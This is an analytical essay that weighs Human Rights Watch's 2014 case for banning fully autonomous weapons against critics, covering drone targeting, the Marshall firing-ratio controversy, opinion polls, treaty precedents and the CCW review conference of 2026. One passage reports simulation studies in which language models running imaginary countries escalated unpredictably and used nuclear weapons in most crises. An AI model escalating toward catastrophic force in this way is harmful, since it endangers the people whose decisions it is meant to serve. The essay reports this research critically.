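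Suppose a commander launches an autonomous drone at dawn to hunt tanks in a valley, with a limit of one expected civilian death per tank. At nine, the enemy begins to retreat along a road, and families fleeing the fighting join the same road. Her limit was reasonable at dawn, but by ten it may allow attacks she would never have ordered if she had been watching.

Schmitt and Thurnher give her three options. She can set a very cautious limit, keep the drone on the ground if no fixed limit would suit, or reprogram it in flight. Reprogramming depends on a radio link, and they want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam such links. The other two options are sound, but they would rule out some of the long, fast-changing missions for which an army might most want the weapon.

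Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument here, though how strong depends on the weapon. The crew of a cruise missile also decides long before impact, but usually chooses a particular building. The commander who launches the tank-hunting drone doesn't know when it will attack or which target it will hit. Better sensors would help it detect the families, but she would still not have judged that attack. A shorter mission and a smaller search area would bring her decision closer to the attack, which supports regulating such weapons as much as banning them.

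### Anger and the reluctance to kill

Claim 5 shifts the focus of the comparison from machines to soldiers. Arkin argued that robots might do better than soldiers because they would feel no fear or anger. Reason's *Killer Robots* quotes him calling the status quo "unacceptable with respect to noncombatant deaths" and opposing a preemptive ban on technology that might reduce such deaths "if done correctly".

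Arkin used a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq as evidence of misconduct. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, 10 percent of the soldiers and Marines surveyed reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. It also quotes the acting Army surgeon general as saying that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

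The survey supports Arkin's point that anger endangers civilians. It does not provide a rate for a machine to beat, because the 10 percent figure includes damage to property and does not measure how many people the troops killed unlawfully. Armies can also reduce misconduct by training soldiers better.

Human Rights Watch conceded that the observation about fear and anger had "some merit", but argued that other emotions protect people, because soldiers feel compassion and are generally reluctant to kill. It relied on Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger, who wrote in *On Killing* (1995) that some soldiers die before they can overcome an "intense resistance" to killing. It also repeated the best-known figure behind the idea, which comes from S.L.A. Marshall, an American journalist who served as an army historian in the Second World War. Marshall reported that usually only 15 to 20 percent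 of troops would fire at the enemy, which Human Rights Watch attributed to an innate hesitancy to kill.

Marshall published the figure in *Men Against Fire* (1947) and said it came from group interviews. He would gather the survivors of an infantry company soon after a fight and question them together until he had reconstructed the action. He used this method on Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943, but it is unclear whether he ever used it to count who had fired.

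Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, looked for the source of the figure and published his findings in 1988. Fredric Smoler, writing in American Heritage (1989), reported them at length:

- Marshall gave the number of companies he had interviewed as about 400, as 603 and later as "something over 500". He said that each company took two to four days. Spiller calculated that even 400 would have kept him busy until the autumn of 1946, well after the war.
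- John Westover, the assistant who was present at most of the interviews in Europe, did not remember Marshall asking who had fired.
- Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no sign of the calculations that such a percentage would need.

Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". The official account of Makin, based partly on Marshall's own manuscript, describes the opposite problem. "Trigger-happy" men fired at bushes and trees and kept firing after officers shouted at them to stop.

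Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, added the account of Frank Brennan, who as a young lieutenant had escorted Marshall to interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered Marshall sitting in a bunker with about half a dozen enlisted men for an hour or two, asking open questions and taking a few notes. Firing came up, but only incidentally. Chambers judged that Marshall's wartime figure was "probably a guess".

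Even an accurate figure would not have proved a resistance to killing. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, lists other reasons a soldier might not shoot: he had no visible target, was exhausted or afraid, did not want to give away his position, or had orders to wait. British and Canadian weapons staff studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945 and seem to have found no widespread failure to fight. When respondents to Canadian infantry questionnaires mentioned the volume of rifle fire, they usually complained that there was too much. Engen acknowledges that some American wartime reports described non-firing as a problem, so Marshall may have noticed something real in some units, but that would not show that humans in general resist killing.

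Drawing mostly on Grossman, Human Rights Watch also cited American Civil War soldiers who loaded their rifles repeatedly without firing and French troops who fired into the air. These cases are open to similar doubts. For example, a terrified soldier in a noisy battle may load his rifle twice without intending to spare anyone.

Even if Marshall was right, his figure concerned armed enemies, and Human Rights Watch could only call it "reasonable to assume" that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill civilians. Marshall also reported that men who operated a machine gun or another weapon as a team fired reliably, and a missile or drone crew is more like them than like a lone rifleman. He reported that the firing rate rose to 55 percent in Korea, and Grossman believes that modern training can raise it to nearly 100 percent. If so, armies have already removed most of the protection that the memorandum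 wants to preserve.

The argument that compassion can protect civilians doesn't depend on these numbers, since a soldier may see that the figure running towards him is a frightened child. But soldiers also act out of hatred, and Schmitt and Thurnher pointed to Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. The memorandum's argument about rulers who turn their forces on their own people is better. Troops sometimes refuse, and a ruler with enough autonomous weapons would need fewer people to obey. Refusal does not always prevent an attack. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army carried out the assault without him. Still, the need for thousands of people to obey is a check on a government, and obedient machines would weaken it however well they distinguished civilians from soldiers.

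### What a ban would give up

Claim 9 concerns the benefits a ban would sacrifice: faster reactions, safer soldiers and perhaps fewer civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch noted that remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers out of danger while a person decides whether to fire. That was a fair reply in 2014, when American drones flew mostly where nobody could jam them. But Schmitt and Thurnher had already given reasons why it might not stay fair: an enemy can cut the link, remote control may be too slow, and by some estimates a single Predator drone needed at least 55 people to operate it.

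The two sides largely agree on the facts about speed. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that future combat may move too fast for human operators, and that an army without autonomous weapons would lose the initiative to one that had them. Human Rights Watch quoted the passage as a warning. If both armies hand decisions to machines to keep up, a small clash could become a large one before anyone could stop it, and each army's purchases would push the other to buy more.

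States in this kind of arms race have a reason to want a treaty, because each may need the weapons only if its rival has them. They also have a reason to fear that their rivals will cheat, especially when a software update may be enough to turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. On this point, Human Rights Watch relied on a plausible mechanism and the size of the possible harm, and offered no evidence of how likely runaway escalation was.

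Human Rights Watch's last reply is a moral objection. It wrote that giving machines control over lethal force would be "deeply problematic from a moral perspective", even if they one day performed better than people. It quoted Heyns, who said that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life and death. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay published by the European Society of International Law, bases a similar rule on human dignity, under which decisions about a person's life, body or property in war should belong entirely to humans.

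This objection would apply just as strongly to a machine that killed half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battles, and no test of accuracy could answer it. Its weakness is that the civilians whom the machine would have saved would die. Arkin would use the machine, and Anderson and Waxman would probably agree. Human Rights Watch wrote that the disturbing nature of such delegation "should trump any arguable benefits", but it did not explain why the principle should outweigh those lives.

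The moral objection depends on a machine making the decision to kill. If Schmitt and Thurnher are right that the person who launches the weapon has already decided, nobody has delegated the decision. The objection is therefore stronger against a weapon that searches widely for people to kill than against one that its operator releases at a particular tank.

### Battlefield use and simulated crises

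The most famous reported case of an autonomous attack is also one of the least certain. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that drones had hunted down retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anybody in those attacks. The manufacturer's chief executive said that an operator had to press a button before the drone would attack.

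Ukraine offers more evidence, mostly from weapons that are only partly autonomous. Since jamming often cuts a drone's link in the last few hundred metres, both sides have fitted drones with software that keeps steering towards a target the pilot has already picked. By the memorandum's definition these drones are still semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out some attacks without human oversight, but this was a manufacturer's account of its own product. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, its security service said that drones which lost their signal had used artificial intelligence to continue along planned routes. The targets were parked bombers, which are about the easiest military targets to distinguish from civilian objects.

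The war has thus shown that Schmitt and Thurnher were right about jamming, and it weakens the reply that piloted drones offer the same benefits. It provides less evidence about claim 2. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. That is a large military gain, but the estimate measures whether the drone hit the target its pilot chose. Calculating an error rate for distinction would require counting how often a machine selecting its own targets mistook a civilian for a fighter, and how often soldiers in the same place would have done so.

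Researchers have tested the fear of escalation only indirectly, by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of them.

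These results are a good reason not to let such models manage a crisis, but they are only loosely relevant to the memorandum's argument, which concerned weapons reacting to each other faster than people could intervene. The models acted as heads of government in games where no lives were at stake, and a drone's targeting software does not make decisions about nuclear strategy.

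## Opinion polls, past weapons treaties and what became of the ban

Human Rights Watch cited public opinion as evidence that the weapons offend the "public conscience" of the Martens Clause (claim 7) and that a ban was politically possible (claim 11). Both times the polling came from a single survey by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

### The 2013 survey

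In May 2013 the polling company YouGov put Carpenter's questions to 1,000 Americans. For the first question, YouGov told them that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop", and asked how they felt about the trend towards using them in war. According to the raw results in Carpenter's *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), 39 percent strongly opposed the trend, 16 percent somewhat opposed it, 16 percent somewhat favoured it, 10 percent strongly favoured it and 18 percent were not sure.

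In total, 55 percent were against and 26 percent in favour. Human Rights Watch reported 68 percent against "of those with a view" because it left out the people who were not sure and divided 55 by the remaining 81. The same calculation raises the share strongly opposed from 39 to 48 percent. The memorandum discloses the exclusion under claim 7 but not under claim 11, where it wrongly says that two-thirds of the sample "came out against the weapons".

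There is a case for leaving out the respondents who were unsure, because they could have ticked "somewhat oppose" and did not, although Carpenter's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) reports that many of them leaned towards caution when she asked them to explain their answers. One wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life."

Human Rights Watch also reported that 73 percent of active-duty military personnel opposed the weapons. This figure seems to include unsure respondents in the total, since the university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), gives it alongside 55 percent for the whole sample. Human Rights Watch printed it next to 68 percent instead, which understated the difference between military personnel and the public. However, the 73 percent probably comes from very few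 people. About one American adult in 200 was on active duty in 2013, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include five or six of them. Among veterans and military families, which are much larger groups, 63 and 62 percent respectively opposed the weapons.

Carpenter's second question bears more directly on claim 11, but the memorandum doesn't use it. She asked about a campaign for a treaty "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life". Fifty-three percent supported the campaign, 19 percent opposed it and 28 percent were not sure. She also randomly varied the wording between "killer robots" and more neutral terms and found no significant difference, which is a good reply to critics who thought the campaign's name explained its public support.

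### How much the question matters

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm the opposition was. In an experiment published in 2016, he asked some Americans a version of Carpenter's question with no context and gave others a scenario, such as one in which the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the Martens Clause because of public opposition.

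Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that his scenarios led respondents by offering reasons to like the weapons but no reasons to fear them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. She also thought he had not measured conscience, which is what holds people back when a practice looks useful. Some people will endorse torture too if a pollster assures them that it works.

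In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he had told some respondents that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out a scenario in which they were less effective because Carpenter had already shown that people disliked them, and he expected this scenario would only increase the opposition. He wrote that he had claimed only to show that opinion on the subject was still malleable, not to measure the public conscience itself.

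Carpenter's argument about method is stronger, at least if the aim is to learn what people think before anyone lobbies them. But Horowitz's result matters more for claim 11, because a government considering a ban and its voters will both hear that the weapons save soldiers' lives.

The campaign later commissioned larger polls from the research company Ipsos. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported the polls of January 2017 and December 2018 and said that public sentiment was "hardening". Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports the third poll and again restates the result as a share of people with a firm opinion. The table restates the results of all five surveys in this way.

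| Survey | Against (%) | In favour (%) | Not sure (%) | Against, without the unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, US, 2013 | 55 | 26 | 18 | 68 |
| Horowitz, US, no context, published 2016 | 48 | 38 | 15 | 56 |
| Ipsos, 23 countries, 2017 | 56 | 24 | 19 | 70 |
| Ipsos, 2018 | 61 | 22 | 17 | 73 |
| Ipsos, 28 countries, 2020 | 62 | 21 | 17 | 75 |

Excluding unsure respondents adds 8 to 14 points each time. The rise in the Ipsos figures may be partly due to a change in which countries were surveyed. Horowitz used a convenience sample, so the gap between his baseline and Carpenter's is weak evidence of any change in opinion.

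Newer polling is less favourable to the campaign. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Yet its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom. Elsewhere, people leaned slightly towards calling it appropriate. The word "defence" probably raised its ratings.

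In a 2025 Gallup survey, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. AI-enabled weapons include far more than fully autonomous ones, but the shift is consistent with the memorandum's concern about an arms race.

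ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,976 adults, contains the most awkward result for a ban on development. In the survey, 79 percent said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and only 21 percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. But 49 percent wanted it to research them without deploying them, and just 13 percent opposed any research. Human Rights Watch can fairly claim that most Americans want a human to decide, but not that they want all work on these weapons to stop.

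### Precaution and blinding lasers

Critics called a ban premature (claim 8) because better technology might solve the legal problems. Human Rights Watch answered with the precautionary principle, which it took from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Human Rights Watch found all three elements present:

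- The threat is that the weapons would transform war and be hard to eliminate afterwards.
- The uncertainty is that nobody can prove that a technical fix would work, or that it wouldn't.
- The cost-effective measure is a treaty, because negotiating and carrying out a treaty costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

The argument is weakest on cost, because Human Rights Watch counted only the expense of diplomacy and implementation. If Schmitt and Thurnher are right that autonomous weapons might one day kill fewer civilians, a ban could also lead to deaths that the weapons would have prevented, and those deaths would be as irreversible as any others. With a serious risk on each side, a government can no longer use the precautionary principle to decide whether to support a ban.

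Human Rights Watch's argument about timing is simpler and stronger. Armies seldom give up a weapon after investing heavily in it, especially while a rival has it, but a state can leave a treaty it regrets. A mistaken ban should therefore be easier to reverse than a mistaken arms race. This is a reason to act early, though states could also do so through a moratorium with a fixed review date, which would carry less risk of permanently ruling out a safer weapon.

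The precedent for banning a weapon early is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had fielded them. They adopted it under the CCW, where they later discussed autonomous weapons. At Red Cross expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, one participant said he could not introduce such a laser in his country because "public opinion would be repulsed at the idea".

But armies gave up little under the protocol. It bans only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so they kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, which can blind people by accident. They had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Autonomy is different because armies want it for jobs they cannot easily do otherwise, such as finding a target after the enemy has jammed the radio link.

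### Whether a ban works better than rules

Under claim 10, Human Rights Watch gave three reasons to prefer a ban to regulation. A ban would be more comprehensive, because armies that own a regulated weapon may misuse it in the heat of battle. It would be easier to enforce, because monitors would not have to argue over each case, such as what counts as a "populated area". It would also stigmatise the weapon, which might restrain even states that never joined the ban.

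The argument about enforcement applies better to landmines than to software. Finding a newly laid antipersonnel mine is enough to establish a violation, but a drone looks the same whether a person or a program picked its target, so an inspector would need the logs. The memorandum's definition would also be hard to apply, because if the ban covers only weapons without "meaningful" human involvement, somebody has to decide case by case whether the involvement was meaningful.

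There is decent evidence that stigma can restrain even countries that don't join a treaty. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines, but its forces had not used them since 1991, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002. Stigma did not, however, stop it from sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024.

The mine treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions are also the main evidence under claim 11 that a ban is realistic. Opponents had often said that neither treaty would ever exist, but 107 states adopted the second. Human Rights Watch called the CCW an "incubator" for both. That is generous, because talks there fell short of a ban under the consensus rule, and willing states then wrote the treaties elsewhere, without the United States, Russia or China.

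Since 2025 some of those willing states have left these treaties. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. Ukraine's withdrawal could not have taken effect during the war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, though the treaty has no provision for suspension.

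These departures only slightly weaken the answer under claim 11, since both treaties still exist and about 160 states remain in the one on mines. They weaken claim 10 more, because five countries that normally respect the law dropped a total ban when they believed they were close to the dire circumstances Human Rights Watch had in mind. The ban still slowed them down, because they had destroyed their stocks and needed to make or buy new mines. A ban on autonomy might cause less delay if an army can restore the function with a software update.

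### The Pentagon's "de facto moratorium"

Human Rights Watch also wrote that the United States had already issued a "de facto moratorium", which it took as evidence that a ban was realistic. It read the Pentagon's directive 3000.09 of November 2012 as prohibiting, for up to ten years, the use of fully autonomous systems to deliver lethal force.

The directive did not do this. It allowed supervised autonomous systems to defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they did not select people as targets. It also allowed autonomous systems to use non-lethal force, such as jamming, against equipment. For anything beyond that, including lethal autonomous weapons, three senior officials had to approve the system before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense could waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The ten years came from an administrative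 clause under which the directive would lapse in November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it.

An approval procedure can work like a moratorium as long as nobody applies or officials always refuse, which may be what Human Rights Watch meant by "de facto". But "prohibits" was the wrong word for a procedure that allows approval. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, it did not turn the procedure into a ban, and it kept the senior review, the waiver and the central requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive fits Anderson and Waxman's proposal for strict internal standards better than the campaign's proposal.

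### Civilian technology

Anderson and Waxman worried that a ban on development would cover components that merely could lead to autonomous weapons (claim 12). Human Rights Watch replied that the ban would cover research only if the technology could be used exclusively for fully autonomous weapons or was explicitly intended for them. Research on self-driving cars would clearly fall outside the ban.

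The same test allows nearly all the technology that now matters. A general-purpose model that recognises vehicles in video has many peaceful uses, so it is not exclusive to weapons, and its maker need not intend any military use. This answers the worry about civilian technology, but it leaves the ban on development covering only the last step, when an army or its contractor connects the model to a weapon. For that step, the memorandum proposes that countries should not be allowed to contract specifically for fully autonomous weapons, and contracts are at least something a government can check.

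A contract dispute made this problem public in 2026. Jungherr and colleagues describe how the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic quarreled over limits that Anthropic wanted on military use of its systems. In its statement, Anthropic defended partially autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine but listed fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance as exceptions to the military uses it supported. The company was trying to restrict what a customer did with a general product, and neither half of the 2014 test covers that until somebody declares an intention to build the weapon.

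### Three requests, twelve years later

The smallest of the memorandum's three requests was for a formal expert group. In November 2014, the CCW's members agreed only to another informal meeting. They created the group two years later, in December 2016, and it first met in November 2017.

The major military powers did not act on the request for national moratoria. By January 2019, 28 states supported a ban, according to Amnesty International (2019). Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, but the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea had refused to support one at the CCW's meeting in November 2018. Public opinion was not changing those governments' positions. In the Ipsos poll the month after the meeting, 52 percent of Americans, 59 percent of Russians and 74 percent of South Koreans opposed the weapons.

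The main request, a treaty, has not been met, and the campaign has changed what it wants the treaty to contain. In 2014 Human Rights Watch wanted an absolute prohibition "rather than regulation". In November 2019 the campaign published elements for a treaty that would impose a general duty to keep meaningful human control, prohibit systems that raise fundamental moral or legal problems, and set positive obligations for all other weapons that select and engage targets. In 2021 the Red Cross similarly recommended banning unpredictable systems and those that target people, and limiting the rest. By November 2026 rights groups were asking for a treaty "restricting the use" of the weapons, in the words of Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty to Restrict* (2026).

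The treaty the campaign now wants is closer to Krishnan's 2009 proposal, which the memorandum rejected under claim 10, than to the memorandum's own position. The campaign would prohibit much more than Krishnan would, but it now also accepts regulating some autonomous weapons instead of banning them all. Its old objections to regulation therefore apply to its own treaty, because armed forces may break the rules in a crisis and monitors will have to argue over individual cases. However, the treaty can cover systems that armed forces already own, such as ships' anti-missile guns, while still forbidding machines that target people.

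### The review conference of November 2026

Pressure for a treaty also grew in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. In October 2026, 163 states backed another, as Stop Killer Robots reported in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. Days before the CCW's review conference opened on 16 November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure at the conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

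Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United States was expected to oppose binding talks. He also cited the campaign's count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that the campaign had counted 98 supporting states at the conference by halfway through the week. States that support a binding instrument do not necessarily support a ban, and under the consensus rule one objection could block either.

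The conference ended with a two-year mandate, until 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal force is undecided. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), advocacy groups blamed mainly Russia for the obstruction, and both Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the technology. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might be seen as falling short. ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

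In 2019 Human Rights Watch said the CCW talks seemed "destined for failure" and called for a new forum by 2021 at the latest. Its model was the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which states negotiated through the General Assembly after the nuclear powers had failed to agree to disarm. A treaty on autonomous weapons made that way could open for signature without Russian or American consent, but at first it would mostly bind countries with no plans to build them.
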